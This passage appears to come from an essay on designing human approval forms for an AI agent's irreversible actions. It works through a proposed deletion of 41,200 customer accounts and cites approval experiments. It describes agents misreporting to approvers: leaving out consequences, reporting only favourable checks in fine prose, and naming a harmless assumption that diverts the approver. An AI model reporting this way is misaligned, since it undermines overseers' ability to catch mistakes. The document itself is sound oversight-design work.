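In the original request, the agent mixed the action it proposed with its argument that the action was safe, and it left out what would happen if that argument was wrong. A form could have a separate field for each of these three things.

| Field | What the approver sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Permanently delete 41,200 customer accounts and their order history. Full list attached, with 20 accounts chosen at random. |
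| Assumption | A customer with no entry in the login column since January 2024 has stopped using the service. |
| Evidence | Login column checked, no entries since that date. Description of the column not opened. Payments not checked. |
| Undo | Only from last night's backup, which nobody has tested. Alternative: disable the accounts for 60 days, then delete them. |

If the agent wrote the third field freely, it might report the first check in excellent prose and leave out the other two. So the company should decide in advance which checks a deletion requires, and the software should fill in the results from its own log. The field would then show "Payments not checked" even if the agent overlooked payments.

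The first and third fields have the most experimental support. In Hossain and colleagues' approval experiment, people approved fewer unsafe actions when the screen showed more facts about the action and the steps that led to it. Poelitz and colleagues also found that precise descriptions helped. Kim and colleagues' trial of sources supports showing evidence, although most of their participants never opened a link. That is a reason to put "payments not checked" on the screen rather than behind a link.

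Support for the second field is less direct, because none of these experiments asked an agent to name the assumption its request depended on. A stated assumption is somewhat like a hedge attached to the right claim, or the case against an answer in a two-sided argument, and both of those can help. But an agent might name a harmless assumption, such as that the retention policy is still in force, and the approver would spend the available time checking it.

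Splitting the request into fields may itself help a little, just as organising the same facts better may have helped in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. But fuller screens take longer to read, which is another reason to use the form only for actions that are hard to reverse.

None of the trials above varied whether approvers could see how to undo an action. There is still a practical reason to include that field, even if the approver misses the mistake. If the company disables the accounts first, customers who use the phone app will be locked out and complain, probably within days, and someone can switch their accounts back on.
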